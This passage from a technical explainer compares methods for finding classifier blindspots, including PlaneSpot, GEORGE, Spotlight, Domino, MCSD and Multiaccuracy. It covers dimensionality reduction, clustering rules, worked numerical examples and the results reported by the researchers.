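where p is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the points under the fitted mixture. Adding a cluster always lets the mixture fit at least as well, so without the first term the largest k would win. In three dimensions, a cluster with a full covariance matrix has 3 numbers for its centre, 6 for its spread and 1 for its share of the images. With 1,000 images, an extra cluster therefore has to raise ln L by more than 5 ln 1,000 ≈ 35.

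Plumb and colleagues tuned w on 20 SpotCheck classifiers:

| Weight w | Discovery rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 |
| 0.025 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |

At w = 0, PlaneSpot forms clusters without using the confidence and uses the errors only to rank the clusters. It still finds more than half of the blindspots, so the two-dimensional map alone separates many of them. The classifier computes the confidence from the 512 features, so the confidence adds no information to them. It must help by restoring something that the reduction to two dimensions lost or blurred.

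With a weight of 0.025, two images at the same point on the map with confidences of 0.2 and 0.9 differ by only 0.0175 in the third column, while positions on the map can differ by up to 1. The weight still has a large effect because a mixture that estimates a separate spread for each column adjusts to each column's scale. Multiplying a column by w changes the density of every cloud by the same factor, which cancels out when the mixture computes the probability that an image belongs to a cloud.

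In theory, any positive weight should then give the same best fit, though w can still affect which clusters the software starts from. This would explain why the big jump comes between 0 and 0.025. The later drop from 0.95 to 0.88 amounts to one or two of the 20 classifiers, so it is weak evidence that 0.025 is better than 0.05. GEORGE got worse when Sohoni and colleagues joined an error measure to the map, but they used a different measure, different images and a different way of choosing the clusters.

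### How many dimensions, and which technique

Plumb and colleagues also varied the reduction on 50 other SpotCheck classifiers:

| Technique | Dimensions | Discovery rate (standard error) | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 (0.045) | 0.027 |
| scvis | 4 | 0.86 (0.043) | 0.021 |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 (0.059) | 0.029 |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 (0.066) | 0.016 |
| PCA | 2 | 0.70 (0.062) | 0.026 |
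| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 (0.040) | 0.011 |

Two and four dimensions work equally well, and the discovery rate falls sharply beyond four. On COCO's photographs, reduced to two dimensions, scvis and t-SNE both had a discovery rate of 0.48 and PCA had 0.33. PCA trails by 0.15 in both tests. Each gap alone is only about twice its standard error, but together they are fairly good evidence that preserving neighbours matters more than preserving variance when reducing to two dimensions.

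The fall from 0.86 to 0.53 has at least two possible explanations. The extra dimensions may contain variation unrelated to the blindspots, as in the zebra example. Selecting the number of clusters by BIC may also give too few. With 16 map dimensions plus the confidence, each cluster with a full covariance matrix has 171 parameters, compared with 10 for the two-dimensional map. An extra cluster then has to raise ln L by about 590 instead of 35. For a blindspot of 60 images, that is nearly 10 per image instead of 0.6, so the mixture would be more likely to merge the blindspot with other images. On the unreduced features, the required rise would be about 457,000, and selection by BIC would almost always give a single cluster.

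Domino's results suggest that using many dimensions is not harmful in itself. Domino searches 128 dimensions by default, yet it reached 0.80 on SpotCheck with the classifier's own features. It uses diagonal covariance matrices and fixes the number of clusters in advance, so it avoids both the huge matrices and the BIC's penalty. Spotlight does not reduce the features at all and reached 0.79. Both scores come from a different set of 100 classifiers than PlaneSpot's 0.53 at 16 dimensions, but the gap is large.

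The ablations therefore show which reduction suits PlaneSpot's clustering step. Plumb and colleagues tested only one clustering method and one source of features, so the ablations don't show whether two dimensions are best for other clustering methods or for CLIP features. They also don't show how many dimensions photographs need. SpotCheck's images vary in only six to eight ways, so two dimensions may capture most of the differences between them, and the researchers tried only two dimensions on COCO's photographs.

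Yan and colleagues use UMAP to reduce BLIP-2's features to ten dimensions, then cluster a car detector's mistakes with HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and leaves isolated points unclustered. They chose ten dimensions based on earlier work on clustering.

### How a map can mislead

A two-dimensional map has to distort some of the distances between images. Suppose a class contains four kinds of image, each equally far from the other three. In 512 dimensions, up to 513 points can all be equally far apart, but on a plane only three can. If the four kinds are placed at the corners of a square, the diagonals are 41% longer than the sides. The distance between two clusters on the map is therefore poor evidence of how similar their images are.

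t-SNE, UMAP and scvis can also break up a group that is continuous in the original features, or draw a gap where the data only thins out. If zebras range smoothly from close-ups to distant herds, a map may show two clusters, and an auditor may look for a distinction that doesn't exist. The opposite can happen too, when two separate groups land on top of each other. De Bodt and colleagues warn that a visual impression can be both misleading and hard to shake off. They add that clustering can distort the data even more than a map, since it replaces each image's position with the number of its cluster.

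Blindspots can also take shapes on the map that a clustering method is unlikely to find. Plumb and colleagues looked for a known blindspot, images of frisbees without dogs or people, and found them scattered like outliers. A Gaussian cloud that covered them would also cover many other images. Black-and-white photographs of baseball teams formed only a very small cluster.

Other blindspots have no clear edge. A classifier for baseball gloves did worse on images of gloves with people away from a baseball field, and its confidence fell gradually towards that part of the map. Its confidence was also low on the surrounding images, although almost all of them showed baseball fields. A method that draws the boundary by confidence alone would include those images and make the blindspot's concept less clear.

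A single blindspot may also appear in several places on the map. One earlier finding was that a classifier missed ties without people. Cats wearing ties sat apart from the other images in this blindspot, so a method would probably return them as a separate group. The auditor would have to combine the groups to arrive at the general description, "ties without people".

### Read the map by eye

A person can look for blindspots directly on a two-dimensional map. Plumb and colleagues coloured each point by the classifier's confidence, so a blindspot should appear as a patch of pale points. They looked at images from different parts of the map and, when they recognised a kind of image, marked the region that best matched it. This can succeed where automatic clustering fails. As described earlier, a person could easily see most of the blindspots that PlaneSpot had merged.

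The maps also added detail to previously reported failures. For example, other researchers had found that a classifier did worse on cups without dining tables. On the map, these images included cups in bathrooms, in living rooms or bedrooms, and in sports stadiums. In the stadium photographs, a cup may cover only a few pixels once the image is shrunk for the classifier. The missing table may therefore have little to do with the failure, and collecting more photographs of cups without tables might not fix it.

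To try a class that earlier work had not discussed, the researchers asked a colleague to pick one from ImageNet, and the colleague chose "library". The map showed that the classifier performed poorly on the outsides of libraries and on single bookshelves. ImageNet also has a class called "bookcase", so the single bookshelves may be a labelling problem rather than a failure of the classifier. Maps can also expose wrong labels more directly. In the class "tench", a group of mislabelled images had an average confidence of 10%, compared with 84% for images of tench underwater.

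These maps were drawn from the classifier's training images. A network can memorise its training images, which would make some weak groups look better than they are, so an auditor should draw the map from held-out images.

These examples are evidence that a map can be useful, but nobody compared people who had a map with people who had only a list of groups. Plumb and colleagues note that nobody has systematically studied the benefits of such maps over automatic clustering. Research on related tools gives partial answers.

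*VLSlice* (2023) tests an interactive tool for finding groups on which an image-text model behaves in a biased way. Users pick a few relevant images from a display of clusters, and the tool suggests similar clusters to add. Users rated it above a simple sorted list on 10 of 12 questions. The average ratings were 6.36 and 4.82 for ease of finding additional images, but almost equal, at 5.73 and 5.45, for confidence in using the tool. The ratings support letting people build groups step by step, but they don't show that the groups were correct. An auditor can build groups this way with or without a two-dimensional map.

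In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether people's descriptions of a model's failures were correct. Fifteen people looked at groups of images on which an object detector had failed and described where they thought it underperformed. The researchers then measured the detector's accuracy on other images that fitted each description. People were right more often with groups from Domino and PlaneSpot than with randomly chosen mistakes. However, a description that fitted more of the images in a group was not significantly more likely to be correct, and people often described the same group differently.

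Someone reading a map faces the same difficulty and also has to decide where each group ends. De Bodt and colleagues recommend treating the patterns people see on a map as hypotheses to test separately, as Plumb and colleagues did with new photographs of tench.

### Match the reduction to the clustering method

For a Gaussian mixture with full covariance matrices, two to four dimensions from scvis are a reasonable start. t-SNE does equally well if the auditor doesn't need to map new images into the same space. For a mixture with diagonal matrices, reducing the features to about 128 dimensions with PCA saves time. For k-means, the unreduced features are worth trying first, given the results with BiT.

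An auditor can cluster the images in 10 or 128 dimensions, then draw a separate two-dimensional map for a person to inspect, with the points coloured by cluster. If a cluster also forms a patch on the map, the patch is less likely to be an artefact of the reduction to two dimensions.

Two quick checks help with the groups that appear only on the map. t-SNE, UMAP and scvis all involve random choices, so the auditor can rerun the reduction with a different random seed and see whether the same images stay together. The auditor can also find the ten nearest neighbours of each image in the group, using the original features, and count how many belong to the group. If a group makes up 5% of the class and only about 5% of those neighbours belong to it, the original features don't support the cluster on the map.

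## Predict membership with Gaussian clusters and other compact regions

After representing each image as a point, a method needs a rule for deciding which points belong to a blindspot. GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino and PlaneSpot all assume that a blindspot is a compact region, with its images close together and other images further away. A few numbers, usually a centre and a size, describe the region, and an auditor can use them to check whether any new image belongs to it.

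The methods differ in the shapes they allow. The simplest region is a ball, which contains every image whose distance from the centre μ is below some limit. A Gaussian cloud with a diagonal covariance matrix gives each feature its own spread σᵢ, so its boundary is

(z₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + … + (z_d − μ_d)²/σ_d² = c,

an ellipse stretched along the axes. A full covariance matrix also lets the ellipse tilt. Suppose a classifier fails on zebras at any distance from the camera, and these images fill an ellipse 10 units long and 1 unit wide. The smallest circle around them has ten times the area of the ellipse, and the extra area may contain other animals.

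The methods also use the classifier's mistakes at different stages. GEORGE usually forms its clusters first and measures the errors afterwards. Spotlight moves its region towards high losses, and Domino uses the labels and predictions while it forms the clusters.

### GEORGE clusters each class separately

GEORGE clusters the images in each labeled class separately. Sohoni and colleagues justify this with a simple model in which the features of each subclass, such as blond men, follow their own Gaussian distribution. Real features may not fit this model, but it is why Sohoni and colleagues looked for Gaussian clusters.

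They first tried k-means and ordinary Gaussian mixtures, but found on inspection that both often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious problem because classifiers often do worst on rare subclasses.

K-means can miss a small group of unusual images because it places its centres to minimise the sum of the squared distances between each image and its nearest centre. Suppose a class has 950 ordinary images, with a variance of 1 along some feature, and 50 unusual images four standard deviations away. Giving each group its own centre leaves a sum of about 1,000. Cutting the large group in half and attaching the unusual images to the nearer half leaves about 860, so minimising the sum splits the large group instead of isolating the small one. A Gaussian mixture can fail in a similar way, because its log-likelihood is also a sum over all the images and the small group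 contributes only 5% of the terms.

With enough clusters, the small group gets its own cluster, but the large group also breaks up into arbitrary pieces. The classifier's accuracy will be low on some of these pieces by chance. If it is right on 90% of a class, a random piece of 10 images has a 7% chance of containing three or more mistakes, so about two of 30 such pieces would be false alarms.

Sohoni and colleagues therefore create extra clusters and then discard most of them:

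1. For each class, GEORGE tries between 2 and 10 clusters and keeps the number with the highest average silhouette score.
2. It splits each cluster into five sub-clusters.
3. It keeps a sub-cluster only if its silhouette score is higher than the score the same images had before the split, and only if it contains some minimum number of images. The remaining images stay in the original cluster.

An image's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. Suppose the 50 unusual images have a = 3 and b = 5 while they share a cluster with ordinary images, which gives a score of 0.4. In a cluster of their own, they might have a = 1 and b = 4. This raises the score to 0.75, so GEORGE keeps the new cluster. Images in the middle of the large group might start with a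 = 1.4 and b = 5, which gives a score of 0.72. If they are split off, the nearest other cluster is the rest of the same group, so they might have a = 1 and b = 1.5. This lowers the score to 0.33, so GEORGE rejects the new cluster.

The table shows the precision and recall of the GEORGE cluster that best matched each weak subclass. The last column gives the share of runs that reached both figures.

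| Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare handwritten eights | 1% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

The clusters contain most of the birds from the weak subgroups, but an auditor opening the cluster for water birds on land might see four water birds on water for every one on land. GEORGE clustered these birds using only the loss component. It did not over-cluster them, because Sohoni and colleagues do not apply over-clustering to one-dimensional representations, where it tends to pick out strange intervals.

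The low recall for lesions without a patch is less of a problem than it looks, because GEORGE often split them usefully into lesions that had needed a biopsy and lesions that had not. In 60% of the runs on handwritten digits, it also divided the sevens into two styles. One small cluster contained many sevens with a bar through the stem, a subclass nobody had labelled in advance, and the classifier was right on less than 90% of that cluster.

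An auditor can use even impure clusters to detect that a classifier has a weakness. On Waterbirds, an ordinary classifier was right on 97.3% of images overall, 76.8% of those in the worst cluster and 63.3% of those in the worst true subclass. The drop in accuracy on the worst cluster was more than half the drop on the worst subclass, but still understated the weakness.

Clustering within classes requires enough images in each class. d'Eon and colleagues could not run GEORGE on ImageNet's validation set because the clustering step failed with only 50 images per class. GEORGE also cannot return one group for a problem that affects several classes, such as poor lighting.

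### Spotlight searches for one high-loss region at a time

Spotlight does not try to describe the images that the classifier handles well. It looks directly for a region with a high average loss. An image with features xᵢ gets the weight

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where μ is the centre of the region and τ controls its size. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to zero at a distance of 1/√τ, so this is a truncated quadratic and not a Gaussian.

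Images outside a region have no influence on it, so a small region in the wrong place cannot move towards a distant blindspot. Spotlight avoids this by starting with a region that contains the whole dataset and gradually allowing it to shrink.

If ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, Spotlight chooses μ and τ to maximise the weighted mean loss

(k₁ℓ₁ + … + k_Nℓ_N) / (k₁ + … + k_N),

subject to k₁ + … + k_N ≥ S.

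For example, if τ = 0.25, the edge lies at a distance of 2. Take three images at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the centre, with losses of 2, 1 and 3. Their weights are 1, 0.75 and 0, so the weighted mean loss is

(1 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 + 0 × 3) / 1.75 ≈ 1.57.

Without the minimum total weight S, Spotlight could shrink the region to the third image alone and reach a mean loss of 3. It would then return only the image with the highest loss. The minimum forces the region to include neighbouring images, which are more likely to share a concept. If S is 2% of 10,000 images, the total weight must be at least 200. The region then contains more than 200 images, because most have a weight below 1. A later section covers how to choose S.

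A strict minimum on the total weight makes the optimisation difficult, so d'Eon and colleagues use a penalty instead. They first applied the penalty only when the total weight fell below the minimum, S, but the search often got stuck on poor solutions. In the final version, the penalty begins while the total weight is still well above S, and this margin narrows as the search continues.

To find another region, Spotlight reduces the loss of the images it has already covered:

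ℓᵢ′ = (1 − kᵢ / max k) ℓᵢ.

In the example, the losses become 0, 0.25 and 3, so the third image would have the most weight in the next search. But an image near the edge of a region keeps most of its loss, so the next region may lie beside the old one. In a test with one planted group of errors, successive regions overlapped heavily and added few new images. An auditor who asks for ten groups may therefore get several versions of the same group.

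The planted-error test used 3,000 ImageNet photographs in 10 broad classes, such as dogs and trucks. Each class contained six kinds, with 50 images per kind. In each of 600 runs, d'Eon and colleagues assigned random class labels to all the images of one kind, without retraining the network. They scored each method by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Spotlight usually scored around 0.7. An ordinary Gaussian mixture sometimes did as well but often did much worse, because its clusters varied widely in size. Spotlight's size was tuned for each dataset by how well the region matched the classifier's mistakes. The mixture also had an advantage, because its 60 clusters matched the exact number of kinds of image.

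GEORGE scored lower than both, but the test was very poorly suited to a method that clusters within each class. Random labels spread the 50 images over ten classes, so a cluster could contain only about five of them. Even a cluster containing only those five would have a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. The result shows that clustering within classes works badly when the errors span several classes, but it provides little evidence about blindspots inside a single class.

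Searching by loss finds weak regions more reliably than clustering that doesn't use the errors. On a face dataset, ImageNet and film ratings, the first region Spotlight found had a higher average loss than any cluster from a Gaussian mixture. On product reviews, two clusters had a higher loss, but both were much smaller.

### Domino models the image, label and prediction together

Domino fits a Gaussian mixture in which each cluster j has a share πⱼ of the images, a centre μⱼ and a diagonal covariance matrix Cⱼ. Each cluster also has two sets of probabilities: pⱼ(y), for an image having the label y, and p̂ⱼ(ŷ), for the classifier predicting ŷ. If zᵢ is the representation of image i, Domino maximises

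Σᵢ ln Σⱼ πⱼ N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Cⱼ) pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ p̂ⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ.

The exponent γ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the image. Domino fits the model by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between computing the probability that each image belongs to each cluster and updating the clusters using these probabilities as weights.

To see the effect of γ, suppose the classifier missed an animal in a photograph. Cluster A consists mostly of correctly classified animals and cluster B mostly of missed ones. The clusters are the same size and have the same mix of labels. The photograph's representation is 20 times as likely under A as under B, but the prediction "no animal" has a probability of 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B.

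- With γ = 1, the odds are 20 × 0.4 to 0.8, or 10 to 1 in favour of A.
- With γ = 10, the odds are 20 × 0.4¹⁰ to 0.8¹⁰, or about 51 to 1 in favour of B.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. A large exponent makes sense because the log density of a 128-number representation is a sum of 128 terms, while the label and prediction add only one term each.

The formula treats the image, label and prediction as independent within a cluster. The product pⱼ(yᵢ) p̂ⱼ(ŷᵢ) is largest when all the images in the cluster have the same label and the same prediction, so Domino favours clusters that contain a single type of outcome, such as missed animals. Spotlight uses only the loss, which is the same for an equally confident false positive and false negative, so it can group both types of error together.

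Separating outcomes can make a weakness look worse than it is. If a classifier misses 60% of zebras with people, a large γ tends to put the missed zebras in one cluster and the recognised ones in another. Reducing γ would bring more of the recognised zebras into the cluster of missed ones.

Domino also initializes its clusters so that each tends to contain one type of outcome. The confusion matrix is a table that sorts images by label and prediction, so a two-class problem has four cells: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Domino starts at least six of its 25 clusters in each cell, with a little random noise so that they differ. Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried starting from k-means on the image representations, but the resulting clusters mixed correct predictions with mistakes.

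This scheme suits two-class problems better than problems with many classes. Ten classes give 100 cells, so 25 clusters cannot start in all of them. An auditor would have to use more clusters or examine a few classes at a time.

The mixture covers all the images, including those the classifier gets right, so Domino has to select the weak clusters afterwards. It ranks them by the total difference between their predictions and labels,

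Σ_y |p̂ⱼ(y) − pⱼ(y)|.

If 90% of a cluster's images are labelled "animal" but the classifier predicts "animal" for only 30%, the difference is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The measure misses clusters whose errors cancel out. If half of a cluster's images are false positives and half are false negatives, every prediction is wrong, but the difference is zero because labels and predictions both divide evenly. Starting each cluster in a single cell makes this less likely. An auditor can also compute each cluster's error rate directly.

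### Domino's test with the same CLIP features

To isolate the grouping step, Eyuboglu and colleagues gave CLIP features to Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight, Multiaccuracy and a baseline that returns the cells of the confusion matrix. On rare and noisy-label slices of natural images, Domino's mixture had an average precision-at-10 of 0.639 (95% confidence interval 0.617 to 0.660). This was 105% higher than the next best method, GEORGE, which implies that GEORGE scored about 0.31.

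The experiment held the representation fixed, but GEORGE, unlike Domino, reduced the features with UMAP and formed its clusters without using the predictions. Part of Domino's lead may come from the error signal, but the test doesn't show how much.

D'Eon and colleagues dispute the result for Spotlight, which they report does not match their own experience. They suspect that a low learning rate reduced its performance. Their concern has some support, because Eyuboglu and colleagues used the public software's default settings, with 1,000 optimisation steps per region, whereas d'Eon and colleagues used 5,000 steps in their own experiments.

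Other results suggest that the gap depends on the test. Domino and Spotlight did almost equally well on SpotCheck when both used the classifier's own features. In the dcbench comparison by Yu and colleagues, Domino had a clear lead on rare slices but only a small one on correlation slices.

The confusion-matrix baseline beat Domino on correlation slices of natural images and also did well on correlation slices of X-rays and EEG recordings. A numerical example shows why its success depends on the cause of the blindspot.

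| | Shortcut | Rare subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the blindspot | 200 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Recall inside the blindspot | 40% | 40% |
| Recall outside the blindspot | 95% | 90% |
| Misses inside the blindspot | 120 | 12 |
| Misses outside the blindspot | 40 | 98 |
| Share of all misses inside the blindspot | 75% | 11% |

With the shortcut, an auditor who opens the false negatives sees mostly images from the blindspot. With the rare subclass, nine in ten false negatives come from outside the blindspot, so the auditor needs a method that also uses the content of the images. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the classifier relies on a strong correlation. This takes no computation beyond the predictions, so it is a sensible first step in any audit.

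### Manifold compactness replaces the centre with neighbours

Yu and colleagues' method, MCSD, doesn't use a centre. It builds on manifold compactness, the count of neighbour links described earlier. If qᵢⱼ is 1 when image j is one of the ten nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, the manifold compactness of a group G is

MC(G) = (1 / |G|) Σ qᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of images in the group. The score is 10 if every image has all ten of its neighbours inside the group, and close to 0 if the images are scattered.

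MCSD gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ,

subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn. The first sum rewards high losses, the second rewards links inside the group, and λ balances the two. The limit αn is a fixed share of the n images, and the αn images with the largest weights form the group.

Suppose the group has room for one more image and λ = 1. A candidate with a loss of 3 and two links to the group would add 3 + 2 = 5 to the objective, while one with a loss of 1 and eight links would add 1 + 8 = 9, so MCSD selects the second. At λ = 0 the links would not count, and MCSD would pick the images with the highest losses.

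Keeping links inside the group also separates it from other images. Each image has exactly ten outgoing links, so for a group of fixed size, every link that stays inside leaves one fewer to cross the boundary. MCSD therefore tends to draw the boundary where few links cross it.

This rule allows long, curved or branching groups. If zebra images form a curved band from close-ups to distant herds, a ball that covers both ends also includes any images between the arms of the curve. MCSD can follow the band because each image needs neighbours only in its own part of the band.

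MCSD can mix separate blindspots because its formula doesn't require the group to be connected. Two separate dense patches can score as well as one. With 3,056 images and α = 5%, the group contains about 153 images. If a blindspot has only 80, MCSD has to fill the other 73 places with other images, possibly from a second blindspot.

Yu and colleagues' measurements on CelebA suggest that blond men, a well-known blindspot, do not form a very compact group in CLIP's representation. The variance of blond men was 39.6, compared with 36.2 for all blond faces and 35.2 for blond women. If men make up about 6% of blond faces, these figures imply that the average squared distance from the men's centre is about 40 for blond men and 48 for blond women. A ball around the men's centre can therefore easily include many women.

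The researchers also found that manifold compactness rose whenever they moved from a broad group to a narrower one, and took this as evidence that the measure captures shared meaning. Their sampling method weakens this evidence. They scored random samples of 150 images from each group, which make up a larger share of a small group, so more of the images' neighbours fall in the sample. The whole dataset scored 0.07, which is about what chance alone would give if the graph covered about 20,000 images (10 × 149 / 20,000 ≈ 0.07).

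The dcbench results are better evidence because they compare the groups with known blindspots. MCSD had the highest precision-at-10 on all three types of slice, as an earlier table shows. It also had the highest average precision, which reflects the ranking of all the images instead of only the top ten.

| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 28.9% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
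| Domino | 29.9% | 37.7% | 31.3% |
| MCSD | 40.3% | 52.4% | 38.4% |

These scores depend on a small neural network as well as the neighbour graph. MCSD selects images from the set it searches but has no rule for new images, so Yu and colleagues trained the network to recognise the selected group and applied it to the test set.

MCSD needs only the loss on each image, so it also works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a detector of pedestrians and traffic lights. The detector's score on pedestrians was 71.4% overall, 57.3% on Spotlight's group and 53.8% on MCSD's. For traffic lights, Spotlight found the weaker group, with a score of 46.3% against 57.3% for MCSD's. The images sampled from both of MCSD's groups showed night scenes, so a developer would know what data to collect.

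On CelebA, the researchers tested whether the groups MCSD found could be used to improve the classifier. They added images of two groups MCSD had found, blond men and dark-haired women in old-fashioned styles, to the training data. Accuracy on the worst annotated group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to only 42.4%. The researchers selected the blond men using CelebA's annotations, so a developer without such labels would first have to find suitable images.

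### Compare the rules

| Method | What it groups | Classes | Shape | How the errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | All images | Within each class | Gaussian clouds, or intervals of a single number | Usually after clustering |
| PlaneSpot | All images | Within each class | Ellipses that can tilt | Confidence as an extra coordinate |
| Domino | All images | Across classes, but usually one label per cluster | Ellipses along the axes | Label and prediction in the likelihood |
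| Spotlight | High-loss regions | Across classes | Balls | Loss in the objective |
| MCSD | High-loss regions | Within or across classes | Free | Loss in the objective |

Methods that group all the images use some clusters for the parts of the data where the classifier does well, which may leave fewer for the parts where it does poorly. D'Eon and colleagues therefore expected Domino to do worse than Spotlight on high-loss regions. Yu and colleagues' results on CelebA fit this prediction. Among blond faces, the classifier's accuracy was 26.3% on Spotlight's group and 34.6% on Domino's. Among other faces, it was 65.9% on Spotlight's group and 82.1% on Domino's.

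However, lower accuracy does not make a group easier to understand. Domino matched the known blindspots on dcbench better than Spotlight did, especially the rare ones. Spotlight may be better for finding out how badly a classifier can fail on a sizeable region, and Domino for finding a group that people can name.

Running time rarely decides the matter. Yu and colleagues measured it on the two classes of CelebA's validation set:

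| Method | 3,056 images | 16,811 images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.3 s | 26.3 s | 20-fold |
| PlaneSpot | 7.1 s | 45.3 s | 6.4-fold |
| Spotlight | 16.8 s | 93.0 s | 5.5-fold |
| MCSD | 39.1 s | 171.0 s | 4.4-fold |

The larger class has 5.5 times as many images, and Spotlight's running time grew in proportion, as d'Eon and colleagues say it should. Domino's time grew much faster, but it was still the quickest method. Domino also finds all its groups in a single fit, whereas Spotlight and MCSD need a new search for each additional group. GEORGE needs much more computation on large classes because an exact silhouette score compares every pair of images. For 16,811 images, that is about 141 million pairs for each clustering it tries.

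For a two-class problem, Domino is a practical next step after the confusion matrix because it is fast and separates false positives from false negatives. Spotlight is more useful when the same problem may affect many classes, as with bad lighting or mislabelled images. MCSD takes minutes longer, but it is worth running when the groups from Domino or Spotlight look mixed, because the blindspot may have a shape that a ball or ellipse cannot fit.

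## Predict membership with linear models and decision trees

An auditor can train a small second model to predict which images the classifier gets wrong. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence et al., 2022) fits a linear model to each class. Multiaccuracy also uses linear models, and Barlow uses a decision tree. These models don't require the images in a blindspot to be close together, so they can mark much broader groups than a cluster can.

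### What a plane and a box can mark

A linear model gives an image with features z the score w · z + b and predicts membership for every image whose score is on one side of zero. With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, so each leaf, or final group, is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Suppose each image has two features, x and y, both between 0 and 10, and the images are spread evenly over this square. The table shows the share of marked images that are mistakes when a rule must mark every mistake. In the last two rows, the tree cuts the square into ten columns and trims each one to fit the mistakes.

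| Where the classifier fails | Best single line | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| A pocket: x and y both between 4 and 6 | 7% | 100%, with 4 splits |
| A diagonal band: x and y differ by less than 1 | 32% | 68%, with 25 splits |
| Above the diagonal: y is greater than x | 100% | 91%, with 18 splits |

The best line for the pocket is x = 4, which marks 60% of the square even though the pocket covers only 4%. The tree isolates the pocket exactly but approximates the diagonal shapes with a staircase. If the representation recorded x + y and x − y instead of x and y, the tree could isolate the band with two splits on x − y. Rotating the axes doesn't change the distances between images, so it wouldn't affect k-means or Spotlight.

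Linear models become more flexible as features are added. If a third feature recorded the distance from the centre of the square, a threshold on that feature would isolate a round pocket. But with 512 features, a linear model can separate the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions on almost any 513 images, even if the mistakes are random. A good fit therefore means little until the auditor tests the model on images it was not fitted to.

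Linear models and decision trees can both struggle when a class has two opposite blindspots. Suppose a classifier fails on orange striped squares and blue plain ones, but not on orange plain or blue striped ones, and all four kinds are equally common. No line in the plane of colour and texture separates the failures from the rest. A tree could separate them with two levels of splits, but a first split on either colour or texture leaves a failure rate of one half on both sides. A procedure that grows the tree one split at a time may therefore choose an irrelevant feature instead.

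### Multiaccuracy corrects predictions

Kim and colleagues designed Multiaccuracy to improve a classifier without access to its internals. It needs the classifier's probabilities and some labelled images from outside the training data. For image i with VAE code zᵢ, it fits a ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (w · zᵢ + b − tᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights. The target t is the derivative of the classifier's loss with respect to its predicted probability f:

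t = 1 / (1 − f − y),

where y is 1 for a positive image and 0 for a negative one. A positive image with a predicted probability of 0.2 has a target of 1 / (1 − 0.2 − 1) = −5, while one at 0.9 has a target of about −1.11. A negative image at 0.9 has a target of 10. A negative target means that the probability should rise, and a larger target means a worse prediction. Kim and colleagues smooth targets beyond 10 so that a few extreme mistakes don't dominate the fit.

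The procedure then works as follows:

1. Divide the images into those that the original classifier predicted to be positive and those it predicted to be negative.
2. Fit the regression to all the images and to each of the two parts. Call the fitted score h.
3. For each fit, compute the average of h × (f − y), which is large when the score tracks the errors. Keep the fit with the largest average.
4. If that average is at most a tolerance α, stop. Otherwise, multiply the odds f / (1 − f) of each image in that part by e^(−ηh), where η sets the step size.
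5. Repeat with a fresh sample of labelled images.

For example, a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.25. If h = −3 and η = 0.5, the update multiplies the odds by e^1.5 ≈ 4.48. The new odds are 1.12, which is a probability of 0.53, so the classifier now predicts "positive". The fresh samples make later rounds less likely to fit noise in the earlier samples. When labelled images are scarce, Kim and colleagues suggest reusing one sample and adding noise to limit overfitting.

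On the face photographs described at the start, the procedure stopped after seven rounds. The error rate on women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, but the rate on men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. Across the 6,880 test faces, the classifier made about 170 fewer mistakes on women and 135 more on men. Kim and colleagues report an overall error of 4.1%, but their figures for women and men imply 4.9%. If 4.9% is right, the VAE codes did no better on these photographs than the classifier's own layers, which gave overall errors of 4.5% and 4.9%.

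A second test used a dataset balanced by gender and skin colour, with only 855 images for the audit. The error rate on dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%. Retraining the network's last two layers on the same images reduced the error rate to 6.8%, but retraining requires access to the network.

### What the guarantee covers

When the procedure stops, the average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) is at most α for every test function c in a chosen family, provided the samples are large enough and the regression finds the best function in the family. If the family includes a function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, along with the negative of that function, the average prediction in the group differs from the average label by at most α divided by the group's share of the data. The guarantee is therefore weaker for rarer groups. With α = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.05 for a group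 that makes up 20% of the images, but can be as large as 0.5 for one that makes up 2%.

It also concerns bias rather than error, so false positives and false negatives can cancel out, as in Domino's ranking. Kim and colleagues do prove a limit on a group's error rate, but it holds only if some function in the family can nearly reproduce the correct labels in that group.

A second result limits how much the error rate can rise for groups that the classifier already handled well. The new error rate is at most three times the old one plus a term that depends on α and the group's size. Kim and colleagues call this limit very pessimistic and expect no increase, but the error rate on men more than quadrupled in their experiment.

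Extra rounds don't let the method isolate a pocket when the scores are linear, because each round subtracts a multiple of h from the log-odds, and a sum of linear functions is still linear. After any number of rounds, the total correction is one linear function for the images the classifier initially predicted to be positive and another for the rest.

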